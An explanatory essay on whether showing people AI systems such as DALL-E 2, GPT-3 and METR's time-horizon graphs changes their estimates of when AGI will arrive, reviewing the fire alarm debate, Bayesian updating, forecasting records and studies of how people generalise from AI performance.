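# Demonstrations of AI progress and public estimates of how near AGI is

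## The proposal to show people DALL-E 2 and GPT-3

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A person's estimate of when it will arrive is their timeline, which they may give as a year, a number of years or a probability by some date. People with long timelines have an easy reason to put off thinking about the dangers of AGI, so some of those who worry about these dangers have looked for ways to shorten the public's timelines. One possible way is a demonstration, which shows an audience an AI system's output or its live use. People can then see for themselves what the system does, whereas they have to take somebody's word for a statistic or an expert's forecast.

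In spring 2022, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters, aimed at policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. Participants posted entries as comments on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, and some were already using GPT-3, a text generator, to write one-line warnings about AI. That exchange led to a suggestion that every argument for AI safety should come with images from DALL-E 2, a new image generator. The proposer wrote that dangerous AI strikes people as science fiction, always a century away, and that no other demonstration had the same gut-level force against that impression. The proposer suggested adding GPT-3's text to longer arguments, as a second best. The proposal cited no poll showing that people think dangerous AI is a century away, though pollsters have asked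 the public about timing.

The proposer also hoped that some pictures would carry a second message. For example, the prompt "AI living with humans" might produce a scene with machines ranked above people. The proposer treated this as a side note because such an image would be hard to get without staging it. A worse problem is that such a picture reflects the wording of the prompt and the images in the training data, so it is not evidence of how an AI system would treat anyone. The main proposal doesn't have this problem, since a good picture is evidence that AI can make good pictures.

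One reader complained that the competition paid for arguments on only one side of the question, optimised to convince, though the rules barred misleading entries and asked for sources. That August, the Center for AI Safety published roughly the best tenth of more than 800 submissions. It said that advances in capability had made AGI easier to discuss and could make safety easier to discuss too. It also asked anyone planning to use the arguments on the public to get in touch first, because outreach carries risks.

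### What the two systems could do

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI published it in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave GPT-3 a prompt with 10 to 100 worked examples of a task and a new case to complete, without further training. GPT-3 could translate, unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use an invented word in a sentence after a single definition. They also asked about 80 Americans to tell its news articles of around 500 words from human ones. The readers were right about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 88% of the time on deliberately bad articles from a much smaller model. GPT-3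 still contradicted itself in longer passages and had trouble with questions like whether cheese melts in the fridge.

Specialists were impressed instead by how GPT-3 gained its abilities. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a workshop on GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. Several expected still larger models to keep improving. An official who reads a paragraph of GPT-3's prose sees only fluent English, and somebody has to add that OpenAI achieved this by making a functionally similar model a hundred times larger.

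DALL-E 2 needed less explaining. OpenAI announced it on 6 April 2022, and Fortune (2022) illustrated the news with a photorealistic corgi on a beach, which a user could get by typing "a corgi on a beach". Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built the system on top of CLIP, an existing model that gives a picture and its caption matching numerical codes. CLIP had learned to do so from roughly 650 million captioned images, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history. DALL-E 2 works in three stages:

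- A first model takes the user's caption and produces the code of an image that would suit it.
- A second model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the code, until it has a small picture of 64 by 64 pixels.
- Two more models enlarge the picture, first to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 1,024 by 1,024.

DALL-E 2's images included things nobody had photographed, such as a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Evaluators preferred DALL-E 2 to the first DALL-E, from January 2021, 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% of the time for matching the caption, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page.

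The jump looked smaller to researchers, who had seen earlier systems. Ramesh and colleagues also compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE, another OpenAI system from 2021. Human judges preferred DALL-E 2 only 48.9% of the time for photorealism and 45.3% for fit with the caption. Variety was the only measure on which they clearly favored it, at 70.5%. How startling people find a demonstration depends partly on how much earlier progress they missed. Those who first saw AI-generated images in April 2022 were seeing all at once what researchers had watched develop in stages.

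The impression DALL-E 2 gives also depends on who chose the examples. Only a limited number of trusted users could type prompts until OpenAI opened a beta version in July 2022, two months after the competition closed. Everyone else saw pictures that somebody had picked out, and Ramesh and colleagues label their own examples "selected". People with access found failures easily. DALL-E 2 tended to mix up the colours when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, and it garbled the text when asked for a sign reading "deep learning". In *Playing with DALL·E 2*, an early user asked for four people playing poker and got figures that didn't look human, though the user wondered whether OpenAI had caused this on purpose to prevent abuse.

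By late 2026, DALL-E 2 and GPT-3 were far behind the newest AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, has grown rapidly.

### Roose's column

The case for showing people these systems reached a much larger readership that summer through Kevin Roose's (2022) New York Times column of 24 August, *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*. After describing several days of playing with DALL-E 2, Roose wrote that few public officials had firsthand experience with tools like GPT-3 or DALL-E 2, and few grasped how quickly the field was moving. He knew of a few efforts to close the gap, such as a three-day "boot camp" that Stanford had held for congressional staff. He warned that unless more politicians and regulators took an interest, the country could repeat its experience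 with social media after the 2016 election, when powerful companies faced ill-informed officials in Washington and the result was gridlock.

Roose wanted less than the LessWrong proposer did. He asked for a "value-neutral" way of talking about what AI can do, said explicitly that officials need not stoke fears of an apocalypse, and told fellow journalists to stop invoking Skynet. His argument supports showing people the systems but doesn't depend on frightening them.

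The column gives one example of AI progress changing a forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformational A.I." by 2036 at 15%, and two years later she raised it to 35%, citing the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3. (The term covers AI that could cause large economic and social changes, such as eliminating most white-collar knowledge jobs, so it isn't quite AGI.) But Cotra studied AI risk for a living and already had an explicit forecast to revise, unlike a legislator shown a picture of a croissant-shaped house. Roose also reported that many sceptics who knew about the same systems called them glorified parrots and still believed AGI was decades off.

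### The fire alarm debate

By then, people worried about AI had been arguing for five years over whether any result could persuade the world that AGI was near. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that none could. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even once they were coughing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

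Yudkowsky thought the students had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but people leave when the alarm rings because it creates common knowledge. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He predicted that there would never be an equivalent alarm for AGI, and that someone could always explain away the signs that it was near.

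Yudkowsky thought so because people are unsure how hard different tasks are for a machine, and the first impressive feats will tend to come in the tasks whose difficulty they most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mainly learned that a machine can play chess by narrow methods. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, seemed to him to use more general techniques, but he couldn't disprove the reply that Go had turned out to be easy too.

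Yudkowsky also didn't trust experts to predict when AGI would arrive. He gave the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. He also cited a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, often called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and they gave an even chance within 44 years. Others were asked nearly the same question, but about automating all occupations, and their answer was 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap to mean that respondents had no real model behind their numbers. Commenters pointed out that the second group had first estimated when several individual jobs would be automated, which may have pushed their final answer later. That weakens the example somewhat, but estimates that shift by 77 years depending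 on how the question is introduced are still not firm.

DALL-E 2 fits Yudkowsky's account of smoke rather well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on AI safety, lists creating art among the feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, along with chess, Go and passing a Turing test. AI has since done all of these without producing general agreement that AGI was close. But Yudkowsky's claim is about common knowledge. A demonstration can fail as a fire alarm and still shift many people's timelines by a few years, which is all the 2022 proposal needs.

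Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, criticized the fire alarm metaphor. She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a real fire alarm rang and people surrounded by impassive actors still stayed put. In her view, alarms mostly help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or carrying the authority of whoever installed them. Grace agreed that shame about seeming afraid makes people less cautious, but she thought it slowed concern without stopping it. She thought concern usually builds as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment early. As far as she could tell, worry about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew in roughly this way, with no single moment of agreement.

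This still leaves a use for demonstrations. Grace observed that someone who says only that AI seems scary is staking their own judgement, and that it is easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" Her other example was the avocado-shaped armchair, a famous image from the first DALL-E. This is close to the LessWrong proposal made eight months later, but Grace's rationale was different, since she saw the picture as a way to help people who are already worried say so. She added that people build fire alarms and decide in advance what will set them off and what everyone should do then. A government could likewise decide in advance which AI results would trigger which measures, instead of relying on people being impressed at the time.

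Much of Grace's evidence is informal (tweets, videos, her own guesses about how housemates would react), as she admits. The main experiment Yudkowsky cites is about how people react to smoke. Neither had measured how a demonstration of AI affects anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

### The chain of claims

The 2022 proposal takes several things for granted at once, and they come apart as follows:

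1. People see what an AI system has produced and accept that the system produced it.
2. They generalise. From good pictures or good prose they conclude that AI as a whole is more capable than they had thought.
3. They shorten their timelines.
4. They become more concerned about danger from AI.
5. They take precautions, or press governments and companies to take them.

People can drop out at any step. Roose's sceptics reached step 1 but refused step 2. His column also mentions technology optimists who believe that progress is speeding up and want it to go faster, so they accept step 3 but reject step 4. If half the people at each step went on to the next, one viewer in eight would get from step 1 to step 4. Grace's worried person with a picture to point at can also go straight to pressing for precautions, without anyone's timeline getting shorter.

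The optimists also note that an investor, a student or a minister may go through the first three steps and then decide to build or fund AI. Publicity of this sort could have the side effect of acceleration, meaning that AI capabilities arrive earlier than they otherwise would, leaving less time for the precautions in step 5.

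## How much a demonstration should change an estimate

A demonstration gives people a reason to shorten their timelines only if it was more likely to happen in a world where AGI comes soon than in one where it comes late. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose an official gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within 15 years, which is odds of 3 to 7. The official then sees a program that can draw anything a user describes. The official judges that such a program had a 60% chance of existing by now if AGI will arrive within 15 years, and a 30% chance otherwise. The ratio is 2, so the odds double to 6 to 7 and the probability rises to 6/13, or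 about 46%.

If no such program had appeared, the official would, by the same rule, have had to multiply the odds by 40/70, lowering the probability to about 20%. Anyone who would shorten their timeline after a good result should lengthen it somewhat when the result doesn't appear.

A result that people fully expected should not change their estimates. If the official had been sure that such programs were coming whether or not AGI was near, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 30%. A ratio of 2 requires some surprise. The program can have had at most a 50% chance of existing if AGI was not near, since twice that is already 100%, so an official who starts at 30% can have been at most 65% confident of seeing it. The same picture can therefore reasonably change a legislator's estimate but not that of a researcher who had already seen GLIDE.

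After GPT-4 came out, readers of the LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) discussed a version of this point. One had often met the argument that nobody should react to GPT-4 because well-informed people had seen it coming three years before, and replied that most people weren't well informed. To them, news about AGI had sounded as breathless as a crypto scam, and only using GPT-4 could show them that it worked and IBM's Watson didn't. That seems right to me by the rule's logic, because someone who had discounted the reports still had something to learn.

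The ratio of 2 in the example is a judgement, and nobody can look up the true figure. Two honest people could look at DALL-E 2 and choose ratios of 3 and 1.1. A second, independent result with a ratio of 2 would raise the official's odds to 12 to 7, or 63%. More pictures from DALL-E 2 wouldn't help much, because after the first few good ones, the next hundred were nearly certain whether or not AGI was near.

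### Selection, reliability and trends

A ratio is easier to work out when the question is how good a system is at one task. Suppose a viewer doesn't know whether a system succeeds 5% or 50% of the time. On one random try, the better system is ten times as likely to succeed. But suppose the presenter makes 20 attempts and shows only the best. The better system is almost certain to succeed at least once. The worse one fails all 20 times with probability 0.95^20, or 36%, so it succeeds at least once 64% of the time. The ratio drops from 10 to about 1.6. A viewer who started with even odds should be 91% confident that the system is the better one after seeing it succeed on one random try, but only 61% confident after seeing a success chosen from 20 attempts.

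Whether selecting the best outputs matters depends on the use. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, accepted the best of ten or even a hundred images as a fair measure for a graphic artist, who will choose among them anyway. They wanted a much higher standard for AI that people must trust where safety is at stake. Some presenters disclose their selection. AI Digest's interactive explainer *How fast is AI improving?* (2023) shows a GPT-4 agent hacking a rock-paper-scissors program and tells readers that this success was cherry-picked because such agents were unreliable. To do the calculation above, a viewer also needs the number of attempts.

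Critics can also select which results to show. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, so a single failure that someone went looking for is about as weak as evidence as a single success.

A viewer learns far more from a handful of random tries. Five successes in ten tries are about 4,000 times as likely from a system that succeeds 50% of the time as from one that succeeds 5% of the time. Reliability also matters more as jobs get longer. If a job has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60% of its jobs, while a system that gets each step right half the time finishes one in a thousand. A demonstration of a single step could look the same for both.

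Even a fair measurement of reliability only describes AI at one point in time, and a timeline also depends on how fast AI is improving. A viewer who learns that AI solves half of some set of problems can't tell whether it solved 45% five years ago or 7% last year. AI Digest's explainer addresses this by putting the same question to models from 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023, and only the 2023 model gets it right. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, although the result still depends on which question was chosen.

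### The MATH forecasts

Numerical forecasts show who was surprised by a result, and by how much. In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley opened a contest to predict AI scores on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare systems over time. One of the four was MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems that Steinhardt's group had compiled. The best system at the time scored 6.9%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and that the actual score was 50.3%. For 2023 they had expected about 21%, and the actual score was about 70%.

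The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose results came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If they had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But timing doesn't fully explain the surprise. Steinhardt had commissioned a separate forecast for 2026 from Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, and the 2022 result was already near its 75th percentile. Steinhardt had also thought the contest's forecast of just over 50% by 2025 was aggressive.

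Progress was faster than forecast in only some areas. The best score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, reached 68% against a forecast of 57.1%, but progress on recognising images altered to fool the system was somewhat slower than expected. Someone who saw only the mathematics results would have overestimated overall progress.

Steinhardt then published a new forecast in July 2022 for the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the result, 69.6%, fell at the forecast's 41st percentile. In a separate tournament that year, superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) at first gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would exceed 55%. They hadn't allowed for Minerva, and they raised their forecasts in the later round. One tournament entry cites Steinhardt's results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". This is better evidence than most that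 a demonstration changed an estimate, because a forecaster wrote down the reason. But it concerns a mathematics benchmark, and even the predicted date for a related achievement, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had hardly moved, which surprised one of Steinhardt's readers.

Forecasters have had mixed success since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research skills were mostly about right. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too conservative by early March.

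### Metaculus dates for AGI

The longest public record of revised estimates for AGI itself comes from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts submitted by the public. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes its two relevant questions. Both require a single system to do everything on a list, though neither list quite amounts to AGI. The easier question, about "weakly general" AI, includes the mathematics section of the SAT and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one includes a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, and enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions.

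The discussion under Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) includes early dates for the easier question. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, gives two dates for the harder one.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Leong |
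| January 2022 | | 2055 | *Futures with Digital Minds* |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| June 2025 | | 2033 | *Futures with Digital Minds* |
| 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

At first, the estimated dates seem to follow the releases. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, and the estimated date for the easier milestone moved 18 years earlier. It moved earlier again just after DALL-E 2, and once more after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

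The pattern is less consistent than it first appears. The early 2020 figure rested on about 20 forecasters. After August 2020, the estimated date moved 15 years further into the future, although GPT-3 was as capable as before. One reader wondered whether people had been expecting a GPT-4 that didn't come. If so, Bayes' rule would support a later estimate, because the absence of an expected result is evidence too.

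DALL-E 2 is also only one possible cause of the fall in April 2022. Leong, writing six days after its announcement, attributed the change to several recent papers, and a reader suggested PaLM, a large language model from Google. Gwern, commenting on the 2023 post, noticed that the dates for the harder question seemed to change direction in December 2021, before either system was announced. Another reader thought the data were too noisy to identify a particular month.

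The group of forecasters had also changed, growing from 284 to 354 on the easier question in the month before Leong's 2022 post. If all 70 newcomers had short timelines and every forecast counted equally, the median would have moved to the original group's 38th percentile without any of the original 284 changing their minds. Metaculus users who arrive because of exciting news are probably not a random sample.

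AI has improved enormously since 2023, yet the forecast date for general AI went from 2031 to 2033 and back to 2030, and the date for weakly general AI moved more than a year and a half later. Forecasters who keep the same date as the years pass are seeing roughly the progress they expected. By 2026 general AI was forecast to be about four years away instead of eight, and progress need not have surprised anyone for that to happen. The steep fall in forecast dates in 2022 should not be treated as a general pattern. In March 2023 one reader of Leong's post extended the falling line until the forecast date matched the current date, and got AGI in October 2025, or by the end of October 2023 using only the data from 2022 onwards.

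### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys of AI researchers partly avoid the problem of a self-selected crowd of forecasters. AI Impacts has repeatedly written to authors at leading conferences to ask when HLMI will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

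The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August and the 2023 survey from 5 to 24 October, according to the version that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in 2025. When the 2022 survey began, GPT-3 was two years old and DALL-E 2 had been public for two months, but the expected date had moved by only one year since 2016. The 13-year change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but GPT-4, Google's Bard, Anthropic's first Claude models and two famous open letters about AI risk also came out in that period, and governments had started to discuss regulation.

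The change is probably real. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023, which raised the number of respondents from 738 to 2,778, but people from the old and new venues had similar opinions. The change between the two surveys was also statistically significant among those who gave a year for each probability (p = .0001). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. That bias might make all the dates too early, but it wouldn't explain why they changed unless it had grown between surveys.

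The meaning of the dates is much less certain. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The wording therefore made a bigger difference than the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents gave a much later date for automating every occupation, as respondents had in the 2016 survey that Yudkowsky cited. That date was 2116, down from 2164 in 2022. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the HLMI and occupation questions, changed some of the statistical methods and got 2073 instead of 2047. Adamczewski prefers to report a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

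Researchers also don't seem to carry a surprise about one task over to everything else. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the expected date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in a 2016 survey, possibly because of new language models. The estimate for human-level AI, meaning machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, was 2060, compared with 2058 for HLMI in 2016. When 49 people from the 2016 survey answered again, their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

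Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The task dates may have moved less partly because most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, which left little room for change. Even so, the difference is hard to explain if respondents reached their general conclusion by watching a system do particular things.

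AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, of October 2025, Grace described its results as "coming soon".

None of these records can show that a release caused a revision, because there is no comparison group of similar researchers who never heard of ChatGPT. A researcher may have changed their mind after using it, reading its technical details, seeing investment rise, or noticing that respected colleagues had changed theirs. The 2022 proposal relies only on the first of these effects. An analyst can narrow down the cause by asking the same people for their estimates before and after a demonstration and recording their reasons, as with MATH, or by randomly assigning what each person sees.

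### The sceptics and their record

Sceptics had an argument for not changing their estimates at all. They thought a program that makes striking pictures was about as likely to appear whether AGI was near or far, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1. Marcus and colleagues called DALL-E 2 "unquestionably extremely impressive" at generating images, but had doubts about its understanding. Language models were known to struggle with negation, and DALL-E 2 seemed to have a similar problem when a prompt specified what should be absent. The researchers also tested its common sense, and thought a commercial artist using it might have trouble getting exactly what a client wanted.

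*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) identified a more specific fault. People give each word in a sentence one role, but DALL-E 2 could use a word twice. When asked for a bat flying over a baseball stadium, it might draw both the animal and the sports equipment. The paper's prompts were written by hand to bring out the fault, so they show that it existed but not how often ordinary users would encounter it. GPT-3 also made mistakes about the physical world, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. A system that lacks such basic knowledge may be matching patterns in its training data, and more fluent prose wouldn't by itself be progress towards AGI.

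Current models no longer make many of these particular errors. Language models answer the cheese question easily, and image generators can put a red cube on a blue one and spell a short sign. GPT-3 could not do competition mathematics, but within three years of its release another model had scored 50% on MATH. In 2023, the AI Impacts respondents still expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish. By mid-2026, AI was proving dozens of theorems. Planned Obsolescence had predicted that January that no AI would get a paper into a top journal that year, and was now inclined to concede that this was wrong, though on reflection the case was less clear-cut.

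Unreliability has lasted longer. Models that can finish a day's software work on some attempts still fail on others. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson pointed to this gap when they distinguished the best of a hundred images from AI that people can trust. It is harder to tell how much better image generators have become at handling negation and double meanings. One success today on a prompt that failed in 2022 is weak evidence, and the famous prompts may now be in the training data.

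This record counts against the view that the errors of 2022 were permanent limits of the method. It counts less against the narrower claim that DALL-E 2's pictures were weak evidence about general intelligence, because what happened later doesn't settle how much a viewer could have inferred at the time. Sceptics have also had to keep changing their examples, which fits the computer scientist Larry Tesler's "AI effect", in which people reserve the word "intelligence" for whatever machines can't do yet.

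### What METR's time horizons support

By 2026, people who wanted to show how fast AI was progressing often used a graph from METR. METR takes a set of software tasks, 228 in its 2026 release, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then runs a model on them and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50%, not how long the model can work unattended. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

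METR plots these horizons against the models' release dates. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling gives a straight line, and small differences in its slope greatly affect when it reaches a given horizon. Going from a horizon of 8 hours (a working day) to one of 2,000 hours (a working year) takes about eight doublings, so each month added to the doubling time delays the 2,000-hour horizon by about eight months.

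The graph avoids several weaknesses of a picture because METR runs many tasks, counts the failures and compares models over time. The dispute is about how far the trend can be extrapolated. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the line to a working week, month and year, and presents its dates as conditional on the trend continuing. Its error bands reflect which models went into the fit and leave out uncertainty about the tasks. It also excludes models with horizons above 16 hours, so the strongest models don't affect the line.

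*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found it a useful and robust way to describe performance. But the method's curve is a convenient shape that isn't based on a theory of why models fail. The horizon also depends on which tasks are chosen and which people the model is compared with, so a model has no single horizon for all kinds of work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* credits METR with the key idea of measuring AI in units of human time, but fits new statistical models to METR's data to try to improve the estimate.

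A model's success on long tasks also depends on how its risk of a fatal mistake changes as it works. If the risk is the same for every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of just over 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes. Long tasks would be easier than this implies if the risk fell after the early part of a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) looked for such a fall in METR's records of tens of thousands of runs and found no evidence of one. The test is limited because only ten of the models in the newer release had horizons of at least 100 minutes, and the way METR filters tasks could bias the result.

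How much the graph should shorten someone's timeline depends on what they already expected. A person who expected steady doubling learns little from one more point on the line, but many forecasters had expected less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that the best 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Those experts now have good reason to expect faster progress on software tasks. To justify an earlier date for AGI, they also have to believe that this progress will carry over to work whose answers are hard to check.

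## How people judge general ability from what they see

Anyone who watches a demonstration has to infer what else the system can do from the one thing it did. This kind of inference is fairly safe with people. Someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add, and a lawyer who drafts good contracts can probably write a polite email. Viewers have judged other people this way all their lives, and most have little other basis for judging an AI system.

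AI systems can do tasks that people find hard and fail at tasks that people find easy. In its first years, ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Researchers call this pattern a jagged frontier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence alongside areas of high error, and warns that a small change in wording can turn a success into a failure. A system that is very good on average can therefore still be hard to judge from a few tries.

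### Carrying a belief from one task to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalize from one of a language model's answers to another. Each participant first estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. The researchers then showed the participant how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature and tracking players' positions in a soccer match, and collected 18,972 responses.

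When the researchers paired questions at random, participants usually didn't change their estimate, so they had to train a program on the early responses to find pairs that would change it. The program predicts, for example, that someone who sees a model fail a chemistry question will reconsider whether it can answer one on metabolism, but that a right answer about a TV sitcom won't affect anyone's view of its arithmetic. It also predicts more changes of mind after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

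This is a problem for the 2022 proposal, which depends on people generalising from a good picture to AI as a whole. However, a correct answer to an exam question is much less surprising than DALL-E 2's pictures were in 2022, and people may generalise more from surprising results.

When participants generalised, they were sometimes wrong. Those who saw a model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a short sum, but Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, answered the economics question correctly and then got the sum wrong. Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well their answers matched what people would expect of them. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. For users who insist on 99% confidence, it came last with 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca.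 The researchers concluded that the largest models can give people false confidence. But the gap is small, and the scores relied on beliefs generated by the program that imitated the participants.

### Projecting human difficulty

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) studied which successes and failures impress people most. The study collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, while people answered 67% correctly. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

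They then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's performance. The average prediction, 80%, was nearly right. But participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Another 222 people made predictions about a randomly chosen person. As the problems got harder, their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux call this "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI.

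Projection also affected how participants responded to new evidence. After learning whether ChatGPT had solved one problem, they revised their estimate of its chances on another. The results imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

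Showing viewers a feat that few people could manage therefore gives them the kind of evidence that most changes their estimates of AI's ability. But participants always predicted performance on another hard mathematics problem, and Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that success on a hard problem may have counted for more partly because it resembled the one being predicted. The experiment doesn't show that success in mathematics changes anyone's opinion of AI's legal or practical abilities.

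Projection can also persist after a lot of experience. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. People were better at the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI was better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 15% did. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, but a larger earlier sample gave the same main result.

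Dreyfuss and Raux found a related pattern outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real answers that other parents had rated equally useless. Some contained mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy, while others contained stranger mistakes. Of those who saw the strange mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the humanlike ones.

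### Newer studies

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected people to rely less on an AI tool after it failed at easy tasks than after it failed at hard ones, but they mostly didn't find this. They showed 577 Americans a tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. Bids fell from 27 to 21 cents as the failures rose from one to five. But bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Only a separate questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be showed the predicted effect.

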